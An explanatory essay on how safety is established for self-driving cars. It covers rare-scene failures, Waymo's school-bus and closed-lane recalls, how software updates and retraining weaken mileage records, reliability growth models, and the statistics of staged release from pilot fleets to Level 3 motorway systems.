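Alterations to an image that people can barely see can change a network's output. In a 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, which Koopman included in his NASA talk, such an alteration stopped a network from recognising a bus. An attacker has to compute this kind of alteration, so it is unlikely to arise by chance. Koopman also reported that ordinary changes, such as haze and a slightly defocused camera, were a significant problem for the networks his colleagues tested. In other examples he gave, a network missed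 a person standing next to a light pole and a target in front of a dark vehicle. Each of these things is common by itself, and the failure came from the combination.

Combinations of objects also change how the car should behave. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. A training set can contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs but too few examples of this difference.

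A network can perform well on common scenes and still fail completely on rare ones. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels driving data, told Tech Brew that traditional car makers have learned to aim for about 99.997% instead of 99.9%. But a network could handle 99.997% of images correctly and still fail on every image of a scene that makes up one image in 100,000. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, see the rarity of dangerous events as a central obstacle, made worse by the very large number of things that can vary in a driving scene.

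Rare cases are not always difficult, however. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, a network may handle a case well even if it never encountered it in development. Other cases are hard no matter how much data there is, such as a pedestrian almost completely hidden behind a parked car. Someone therefore has to test the function on rare scenes to find out which ones make it fail, but the developer cannot anticipate all of these scenes, least of all those that consist of an unusual pattern of pixels and have no name.

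### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the standard for functions that fall short even though no component has failed. It sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's aim as minimising hazardous situations, both known and unknown.

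| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The car has passed a test of the situation | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| Hazardous | Engineers have found the failure and must fix it or exclude the situation | The car would fail, and nobody has found out |

Developers work through the table in two steps. They first search for conditions that expose a weakness, which the standard calls triggering events, and so move situations from unknown to known. They then improve the function or restrict its operating domain until the known hazards are acceptable. The Good-Turing method estimates how often the fleet will run into the unknown hazardous area, but it cannot identify the situations in it.

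Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues warn that repeated miles on the same quiet highways add little to the search for rare events. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) considered a large test programme with 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked with 10 million miles of road tests. Under the Poisson model, a situation that arises on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. The simulation won't cover that situation unless someone thought to include it.

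Koopman and Wagner conclude that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may cost too much. A developer could fix everything it found and sincerely believe the car is safe, yet still have little reason for confidence. They would accept release on a reasonable expectation of safety, provided the developer then investigates every incident and near miss in operation. Critics could object that this moves part of the test onto the public. Koopman and Wagner partly anticipate this objection by ruling out later updates as an excuse for weak testing.

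Engineers can also look for hazards without waiting to encounter them on the road. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) presents a method for systematically cataloguing road hazards, because testing and fleet data seldom contain them. Such a catalogue makes omissions less likely, but it does not show how often each hazard occurs.

### The fleet as a search tool

Makers can reply to the heavy-tail argument that they don't need every mile to be informative, because a large fleet can pick out the few that are. Bee Maps, a company that sells driving data, calls a fleet "an instrument for discovering the parts of reality" that models handle worst. *The miles that matter*, from Nexar, which also sells such data, says one well-chosen mile can be worth thousands of average ones. Both companies profit from this view, but their reasoning is sound.

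The search starts with triggers that engineers define in advance, such as hard braking, a driver taking over, or a disagreement between the camera and another sensor. When one occurs, the car saves and uploads a few seconds of data. Engineers look for patterns in these clips, collect more scenes of the same kind from the fleet, and add them to the training set. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools with a similar purpose that use generative AI and structured checks to turn rare failures into targeted training.

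Shadow mode extends the search to unreleased software. The new version runs in a customer's car and receives the sensor data, but it cannot steer or brake. The car compares the software's choices with the driver's actions and reports large differences. A maker can thus test a version over millions of real miles at no risk to the people in the car.

This improves the function most where a hazard is rare for one car but frequent for the fleet. A million cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year cover 12 billion miles. In that year they would meet each of Koopman's 100 hazard types about 120 times, which could be enough to train and test a fix. With his heavy tail, they would have about 12,000 surprises, or 33 a day, but would meet only 11% of the hazard types. If engineers fixed every type the cars met, the average distance between surprises would grow only from 1 million miles to 1.13 million.

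Mobileye reaches a similar result for the training itself. In Mobileye's *Driving the long tail*, the frequency of the i-th most common scene is proportional to i^(−β), and a network's error falls with the amount of data D roughly as D^(−α), with:

α = (β − 1) / 2β

For β = 1.25, a heavy tail, α is 0.1 and halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. For β = 2, it takes 16 times as much. Mobileye considers an α of about 0.1 realistic for driving. The result applies to learning from data as they come in, so it also supports choosing scenes deliberately, as makers do with triggers.

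The search does not measure how often the car will fail, because the collected clips are a deliberately unrepresentative sample. If a network handles 95% of them correctly, that figure can't be used to calculate its failure rate per mile. Triggers also capture only the events that set them off, so they may miss a confident mistake in which the car doesn't brake, swerve or touch anything.

In shadow mode, a difference between the driver's choice and the software's is often not an error. Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* notes that a driver often has several safe choices, such as merging left or right, and the data contain only the one the driver made. Because the software never acts, shadow mode also doesn't show how other road users would have responded to it. The comparison requires a human driver, so it can't be made in a driverless car.

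### Waymo's cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, whom Blad (2026) cited in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. At that rate, even one failure in a thousand encounters would mean several illegal passes a week.

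Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Government Technology. In October, federal investigators opened a case after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and late November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

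The 100 million miles were of little use here. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, so most of those miles were driven on earlier versions. Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025, however, so the problem may have begun before August. Also, none of the recalled software's violations led to a collision, so a count of crashes would not have shown that the cars were passing buses.

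The cause was also one that few people would have thought to test for. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes recall documents in which Waymo explained that it had designed the system to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on to clear the path, when it should have waited. The failure could therefore occur even when the car had detected the bus.

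Waymo updated the whole fleet by 17 November. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it called its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around Austin's schools. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. But by late January 2026 Austin's count of violations had risen to 23, and the school district told Blad that violations had continued after the recall.

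At least one of these had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car requested help when it should have and the human assistant made the error, so retraining the car on more pictures of buses would not have prevented it.

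In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The update may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer, Waymo's fleet grew, and schools and reporters were paying more attention. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter before and after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which suggests improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

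The case also weakens the heavy-tail example's assumption that engineers can fix whatever they find. Koopman cites a report in *Wired* that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single network handles everything from camera to steering and faulty behavior is hard to remove, but he calls this speculation. If fixes worked for only half of the hazard types found, even his car with 100 types would improve to one surprise per 2 million miles, instead of one per 22 billion.

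### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo issued several more recalls in 2026 for situations that its cars misjudged. On 20 April an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, a hazard that is rare in most places but foreseeable. Ten days later the company filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) reports that Waymo was by then publishing safety figures based on 170 million driverless miles.

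Construction zones are far more common. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer, and the same kind of failure happened again, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026). The company counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways.

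On 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One dealt with the closed freeway lanes, and the other with cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second recall followed a collision in which something had briefly hidden the officer from the car, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

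These failures are compatible with the low crash rate that Waymo reports, which needs separate examination. Such mistakes usually injure no one, because no worker is standing in the closed lane and no child steps out from behind the bus. A fleet can therefore drive many miles with few injuries while repeating a behaviour that will eventually injure someone, and only a record of the behaviour itself would reveal it early. By the end of November, Waymo had no software fix for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways instead. This removes the hazard while the restriction lasts but does not change the driving function.

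## What a software update does to the mileage record

When Waymo changes its software to keep cars out of closed lanes, its miles so far will have been driven by an older version. Every update raises this problem for the argument from mileage, whose third premise is that the software stays the same. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Koopman and Wagner list software changes during a road-testing campaign as a threat to its validity, and expect that repeating the full campaign before each update would cost too much. How much of the old record a maker can still use depends partly on how much of the car's driving the update affects.

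### Patches and retraining

Engineers can often limit what a patch to conventional code affects. If they change how long a stopped car waits before switching on its hazard lights, they can trace which other parts of the program use that rule and retest only those.

In October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta to a group of customers, and some of their cars then braked for no reason. Tesla went back to the previous version and recalled 11,704 cars. It traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips, which caused a neural network to misjudge the speed of other vehicles.

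Retraining a network is much harder to confine, because most of its weights contribute to its output for every image. In a basic training step, the algorithm changes the weights by −η∇L. Here L is the network's error on the training examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. For any other image x, the network's output f(x) then changes by approximately:

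Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇L

A training step on one image leaves the network's output for another unchanged only if the gradients for the two images are at right angles, which rarely happens exactly. A developer who adds pictures of construction vests to the training set therefore also shifts the network's output for a cyclist at dusk. Each shift is tiny, but over many thousands of steps they can add up to a different decision. Many of the shifts are improvements, but nobody can tell from the new weights which images the network now handles worse.

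Developers reduce the risk by mixing old examples with the new ones. If a car has separate networks for traffic signs and pedestrians, its maker can also retrain one and leave the other unchanged. That is harder with an end-to-end network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions of a learned component probably cannot support a reliability claim for the current one, because engineers cannot explain how the models work.

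### The proven in use argument

Safety standards allow credit for past operation through the "proven in use" argument, in which a maker supports using an existing part in a new product by showing that the part has had long service with few failures. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, the record must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). The record of even a slightly different version therefore does not count.

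*Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*, the part of ISO 26262 that covers change management, also covers the argument from a service record. A worked example from ISO (2012) has separate steps for defining the candidate (the part that would receive the credit), analysing changes and setting target values. A radar sensor that a maker carries over unchanged from one model to the next is a natural candidate, but a network that the maker retrains every few weeks is a poor one because each release is a new candidate with no service record.

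The condition that use must not change matters even when the software stays the same. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its makers reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. The first Ariane 5 was lost within a minute of its launch in 1996.

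Salako and colleagues object that the conditions are too strict. They argue that a small change can make a system far less reliable but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant evidence. It is hard to say how much less weight that record should get after an update. Their objection applies to software in general and is weaker for a retrained network, because a small addition to the training data doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

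A maker can also try to leave unchanged the part that safety depends on, which Jackson and colleagues call a small trusted base. In their design, a simple monitor blocks any action unless the main software supplies evidence that the action is safe, such as laser readings that show a clear road ahead. The maker could then retrain the main software without verifying the monitor again, but the mileage record would still lose some of its value. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the learned software also changes the set of failures that a safety subsystem has to catch. A monitor that caught every dangerous error in the old version may miss some in the new one.

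### Miles per version

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives a new release every four weeks collects 16 million miles on each version. If nobody dies in that time, the zero-failure bound is 3 divided by 16 million, or about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 17 times the human rate of 1.09. The fleet would have to keep one version for 69 weeks to collect the 275 million miles that would support a claim of parity.

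If the fleet drives 272 million miles over 17 versions without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is close to the human rate. But this bound applies to the average of the 17 versions. If the first 16 had a death rate of zero, the latest could have a rate 17 times the human one without conflicting with the record at 95% confidence.

The same fleet's mileage provides much more evidence about crashes. A version with half the human rate of police-reported crashes would need about 6.5 million miles to show that it is better than human drivers, at 95% confidence and with 80% power. The fleet drives that far in less than two weeks. If the version's crash rate were only 20% below the human rate, it would need 65 million miles, or four release cycles. Frequent updates therefore leave enough time to detect large differences in crash rates, but almost none to draw conclusions about deaths.

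### Reliability growth models

Makers can reply that their versions are related, because each one fixes errors in the one before, so the record should show a trend. Reliability growth models use such a trend to make forecasts. In these models, each software fault is a source of random failures. After each failure, developers try to remove the fault, and the model predicts the distance to the next failure from the distances between past ones.

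Zhao and colleagues applied eight of these models to 51 months of Waymo's test driving in California. The data contained 528 disengagements, when control passed from the system to the test driver. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the random placement to check whether it affected the results. After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next one.

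In the Goel-Okumoto model, each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each repair lowers it by the same percentage, so later repairs reduce it by less. The Musa-Okumoto assumption seems more realistic for driving if the frequent hazards turn up first.

To check the forecasts, the researchers looked at the probability each model had assigned to a distance no longer than the one actually observed. For a well-calibrated model, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Goel-Okumoto gave some of the more optimistic forecasts, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

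The researchers then corrected each model for its own past errors. This brought the forecasts closer together and greatly reduced the bias of most models, although it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. The best estimate for the end of the period was 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

A forecast like this is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject it as proof that a system is safe enough. Even if a model's past forecasts were accurate, it cannot give high confidence in the most important forecast, the one after the latest change. That change may have sharply increased the failure rate, and the model cannot account for this until the next failure. A test fleet would soon detect the increase if the failures are disengagements that happen every few thousand miles. The wait for a death could be many millions of miles, and a single company has too few deaths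 to fit a trend.

A falling rate of disengagements also doesn't necessarily mean the car is safer. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more, pay less attention, and fail to take over when they should.

### Replacing a system with a better one

If an assessor believes that a new version is no worse than the old one, the old version's record should provide some evidence about the new one. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much, using conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable assumptions that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. Their examples use failures per demand, as for a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when required.

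In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%, because the assessor's doubts allow for the possibility that it always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and a thousand reduce it to just over 0.1%. More tests without a failure can't bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor hasn't stated any belief that either system is better than that.

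The assessor can get past this limit with stronger beliefs about the old system, such as some confidence that it has no faults. Such a belief may be reasonable for simple shutdown software, but it is hard to defend for a learned driving function, because such systems fail in operation.

An assessor might instead take everything the record shows about the old system as the starting point for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of about one in 1,000 demands, and the new one passes 100,000 tests. This approach then gives an expected rate of about 9 failures per million demands, while the conservative method gives 26. The estimates differ because the improvement may have turned a very bad system, which testing would soon expose, into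 a mediocre one that can pass a great many tests.

Salako and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to cars. In their example a car moves to a new city, but the same mathematics covers a new version on the same roads. The assessor is 90% confident that each version is about 100 times safer than human drivers, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. With the human rate rounded to one death per 100 million miles, one of their formulas gives these distances for 95% confidence in parity:

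| Death-free miles on the old version | Death-free miles needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 76 million |
| 16 million | 74 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A fleet that collects 16 million miles per version gains almost nothing from the previous version's mileage. It would still need 74 million new miles and would replace the software long before it had driven them. The best case in the table requires 460 million miles on one old version, which would take this fleet more than two years. The fleet would then need slightly more than one release cycle of driving on the new version.

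The increase at the bottom of the table comes from the assessor's 5% doubt. After billions of clean miles, the old version is probably nearly perfect. The assessor's stated beliefs still allow the new version to be slightly worse than a human driver in that case, so the worst-case calculation assumes it is. This is extremely cautious, and an assessor who could rule out such a fall in quality would need fewer miles. Littlewood and colleagues concede that their estimates may be too conservative to use directly in a safety argument, but recommend them as a check on how optimistic other methods are.

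The results depend on the assessor's confidence that an update has not made the software less reliable. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since programmers succeed more often than they do harm. Salako and colleagues would base the figure on how often fixes to similar systems have reduced reliability. A maker with dozens of past releases could calculate that rate for its own software, provided it measured every release in the same way.

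### Replaying recorded drives

Engineers can also run a new version on sensor data recorded during the old miles, so the recordings keep much of their value after an update even if the safety record does not. The engineers compare the new version's output with the previous version's and with what was really on the road. This is a form of regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to find what no longer works.

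Replay can find errors that don't show up in an average. Suppose the old version handles 950 of 1,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new one handles 975. The new version may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 15 new ones. With replay, the maker can find those 15 before release instead of waiting for similar scenes to come up again on the road.

However, the recording does not change in response to what the new version does. If the new version brakes earlier than the car did on the original drive, the images that follow no longer show what its cameras would have seen. Replay is therefore best suited to testing perception. To test driving decisions, engineers need a simulation in which other road users respond to the car.

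The recordings also contain only situations that the fleet has encountered and saved, and developers want to train on the hardest ones. Koopman and Wagner call it clearly undesirable to train a system on its safety validation data, but warn that this can happen by accident. Passing a test on scenes from its own training set is little evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar ones. Even if it passes 10,000 scenes that the developers held back from training, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 3 in 10,000 for scenes of that kind.

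### Tesla's version 15

Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 21 November 2026, starting with customers in its early access programme. It announced an upgrade to every part of the end-to-end driving network and "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, reprinted in full in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla attributes the gain to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and says this improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x".

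Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said how it measured the rate. Phil Duan, one of its self-driving engineers, said the comparison was with version 14, but that version had several releases. The claim also does not include the number of miles, the kinds of roads or the number of interventions behind it. Customers had only just begun to receive version 15, so the figure presumably comes from Tesla's own test drives, simulation or replay.

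The labels that drivers gave to their interventions are a doubtful source. In version 14, drivers who took over had to choose between "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other" on the screen. According to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), many owners pressed "Critical" out of annoyance with the menu, which version 15 no longer has. It is unknown whether Tesla used these labels for its claim. If it did, the count of critical interventions for version 14 was too high, and version 15 has no equivalent count for comparison.

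With a clear definition, Tesla could test the claim quickly. Suppose drivers of version 14 had to make a critical intervention every 1,000 miles, and drivers of version 15 every 25,000. A million miles on each version would produce about 1,000 and 40 interventions, enough to put the improvement between roughly 19-fold and 36-fold. For a fair comparison, the two versions would need similar roads and drivers. Even then, the result would not show that deaths had fallen by the same factor, because the new encoder may not have fixed the rare failures that kill people.

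In 2024 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version 12.4 would drive 5 to 10 times more miles per intervention, but Tesla ran into problems in testing and decided against a wide release, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024). Hogan (2024), in *Tesla 'Full-Self Driving' Still Drives On The Wrong Side Of The Road*, called the version erratic and aggressive, and mentioned Musk's explanation that its training had relied too much on interventions. If Musk was right, retraining on examples meant to correct some mistakes made the driving worse elsewhere.

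The public figures for the next version, 12.5, were too sparse to show whether it was better than version 12.3.6. Electrek reported that volunteers had logged 331 miles between critical disengagements with version 12.5, compared with 181 for version 12.3.6. But the newer figure came from 1,591 miles, which implies only about five critical disengagements. Its 95% range runs from about 140 to 980 miles, so the data were compatible with both no improvement and a fivefold one.

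Miles on earlier versions cannot count as miles driven by version 15. Tesla replaced the vision encoder and says that it upgraded the rest of the network too, so version 15 does not meet the proven-in-use condition that the system be identical. The collision figures that Tesla published in October 2026 also come from earlier software. Tesla could treat the old record as a minimum for version 15's safety only with good evidence that version 15 is no worse in the situations that kill people, and a 25-fold gain in an undefined measure is not such evidence. The old miles can still provide scenes for replay and a baseline for comparison, and Tesla's release history could show how often its updates have made the driving worse.

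## Releasing automation in stages

Software updates often expand how a driving system can be used. An update may raise the system's maximum speed, let it drive in a new city, or allow the driver to look away from the road. Each of these changes begins a new stage, which the maker usually justifies with the record from the previous one.

### What a maker can stage

A release can proceed along at least five dimensions, and makers often move along several at once.

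| Dimension | Example of a step | What the earlier record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | From a system the driver supervises to one that lets the driver read | Whether the car copes when nobody is watching the road |
| Speed | From 60 to 95 km/h | Whether the car recognises obstacles far enough ahead |
| Place, weather and time of day | From a dry suburb to a dense city | How the car handles local roads and hazards |
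| Fleet size | From 100 cars to 10,000 | Which failures are too rare for 100 cars to meet |
| Safety driver | From a test car with a trained driver to an empty one | How many crashes the driver prevented |

Staging by level changes the human's job, though the roads may stay the same. Tesla is taking this approach as it moves from supervised customers' cars to driverless taxis. The main difficulty in interpreting its good record is that the supervising driver may account for it. Waymo stages mainly by place, changing the roads while keeping the human's role the same. The main difficulty with this approach is that miles driven in one city may not resemble those in the next. Waymo also removes a safety driver when it prepares a new city, so the two forms overlap in practice.

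Raising the speed alone can be a large step. With firm braking of 8 m/s², a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 60 km/h, 44 metres from 95 km/h and 81 metres from 130 km/h, not counting the distance it covers before braking begins. A camera network that recognises a lost tyre at 50 metres may therefore be good enough for a traffic jam but recognise the tyre far too late on an open motorway.

### The case for staging

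Supporters of staged release assume that early stages limit harm, that each stage yields evidence no test track could supply, and that this evidence carries over to the next stage. If all three assumptions hold, a maker can escape the approval trap by increasing exposure as confidence grows.

Starting with a small fleet is a strong way to limit harm, provided that somebody notices if the cars are unsafe and can stop them. Suppose a car has ten times the death rate of human drivers, or 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. A pilot fleet of 100 such cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would kill about one person every two years. A million of them in private hands, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would kill about 1,300 people a year.

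But the pilot fleet would also have a 58% chance of getting through its first year without a death. The expected number of deaths in a stage is the death rate multiplied by the miles driven, and that number also determines how likely the stage is to expose a car with an unacceptable death rate. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, the stage must be long enough for such a car to kill three people on average. A stage small enough to be nearly harmless therefore provides very little evidence about the death rate.

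The pilot fleet can provide much more evidence about frequent events than about deaths. At the human rate, it would have nine or ten police-reported crashes in a year. At ten times that rate, it would have about 95, and its operator would know within weeks. Koopman and Wagner expect that fixing the causes of near misses can build confidence faster than losses occur. They also insist that a small pilot needs its own decision that the car is expected to be safe enough at that scale. Near misses help predict deaths only to the extent that they have the same causes.

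The carry-over of evidence is harder to defend, because makers normally begin where driving is easy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues supported carrying a winter record over to summer with a drop in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% of driving. A company that moves from a quiet suburb to a city centre faces a rise in adverse scenarios instead. Starting with easy roads limits early harm, but it also makes the old record least informative about the roads that come next.

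### How far one stage can justify the next

After n miles without a death, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is 3/n deaths per mile. A car with that rate would kill three people on average over the next n miles and would have only a 5% chance of completing them without a death. A stage without a death therefore cannot, by itself, justify another stage of the same length.

To keep the chance of a death at that rate below 5%, the next stage could be no longer than n/58, or less than 2% of the distance already driven. At that pace, a fleet would need 41 stages to double its total distance. Real fleets expand much faster, and makers need other evidence to justify doing so.

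Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much evidence is needed besides past safe driving. Their method gives the probability that a fleet will have no mishap over a limited future distance, called the confidence horizon, rather than proof of a failure rate. A mishap can be a death, any accident, or another event the assessor chooses to count.

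The assessor starts with a prior confidence P that the car has no fault that could cause a mishap, in which case it will never cause one, however far it drives. If the car does have such faults, the method assumes the least favourable rate at which they cause mishaps. A car with a very high rate would probably have failed already, so the worst case is a rate low enough for the car to survive the past miles but high enough for it to fail in the next stage.

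Let x be the chance that a faulty car would have survived the past miles, and let the next stage be k times as long as the past driving. The probability of no mishap in the next stage is then:

[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

The assessor uses the value of x that makes this result smallest. For P = 90% and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, which corresponds to a car that averages one mishap per 2.7 times the distance driven so far, and the result is 94%. With 92% prior confidence, the result reaches 95%, so the fleet could drive five times its past distance. The zero-failure bound alone supported one fifty-eighth of the past distance.

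Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence that different steps require:

| Length of next stage, compared with past driving | For 90% confidence in no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |
| 20% | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If the next stage is a hundred times as long as the record, the past driving adds almost nothing, so the assessor must already have nearly all of the required confidence. A short stage requires much less prior confidence. For example, an assessor who gives the car only an even chance of being free of dangerous faults can still be 95% confident about a stage one fifth as long as the last.

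A growing fleet uses up its confidence horizon faster. With k = 5, a year of clean driving supports five more years if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time becomes √(k + 1) − 1 times the past period. One clean year then supports about 1.45 more. After five clean years the horizon would be 7.2 years, but doubling production at that point would cut it to 5.8. For a fleet that doubles every year, the horizon stays at about 2.6 years, however long its clean record becomes.

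Aircraft makers face a similar problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights in service. Nobody can show in advance that a type will never fail in service. The certifier instead needs enough confidence that a few aircraft will fly without failure for the first six months, and can use that experience to support confidence in a larger fleet over the next six.

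Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can be very confident that a learned driving function in an ordinary road car has no dangerous faults, so they rely instead on confidence that its accident rate is very low. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million km, and wants 90% confidence in each new stage. These figures allow each stage to include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 car-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

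The calculation is a reasonable approximation for the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres at the assumed pace. Over longer distances, the small accident rate that the assessor accepted can no longer be ignored. The first month is also an exception. No driving supports it yet, so its worst-case chance of passing without a mishap is just the prior 80%, which is less than the decision maker wants.

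This version of the method no longer provides confidence after a single mishap, because the mishap proves that the car has faults. That is sensible in a short pilot, but a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually kill someone. A fleet as safe as human drivers has a 10% chance of a death within about 10 million miles and a 50% chance within 64 million. The method also requires that the car and its use stay the same, or that the maker can show that any changes do no harm. It therefore suits the early phase of a robotaxi service better than its later growth.

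The prior confidence has to come from simulation, component tests and verification of safety monitors, and it may be too high. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong a safety assessment made before operation can be.

### Level 3 on motorways

The clearest attempt to move through the SAE levels one at a time took place on motorways under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping and also set out stages by speed. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* gives the original speed limit as 60 km/h. In June 2022 the responsible UN forum adopted an amendment that allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes. Driving Vision News reported that the amendment would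 take effect in January 2023.

Driving Vision News wrote that the amendment, which more than doubled the UN's speed limit, built on experience in various countries. At the time of the vote, there was very little experience with customers' cars. Honda had leased out a series of 100 cars in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz had been selling Drive Pilot in Germany for about a month.

| System | Top speed at Level 3 | Introduction | Status in late 2026 |
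|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | 60 km/h | Announced in 2017 | Abandoned in 2020, never released |
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 50 km/h | 2021, 100 leased cars in Japan | Car out of production |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany | 2022 in Germany, 2023 in the United States | Withdrawn, successor in development |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | 2024 in Germany | Dropped in the 2026 facelift |

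Audi presented its system in the A8 luxury saloon before any international rule existed under which it could be approved. By the time Regulation 157 was ready, the car was well into its production life, and Audi gave up the plan, so the system logged no customer miles at Level 3.

Honda began with an unusually small release of 100 leased cars, after it reported simulating about 10 million situations and driving 1.3 million km on expressways. If each car then drove 10,000 km a year on expressways, the fleet would need more than a year to match the test distance. By Bishop and colleagues' table, 95% confidence in a mishap-free first year would require a prior confidence of roughly 80%, assuming no mishaps in testing and unchanged software. The small fleet therefore made the first stage easier to justify, but it could add little evidence for a larger one.

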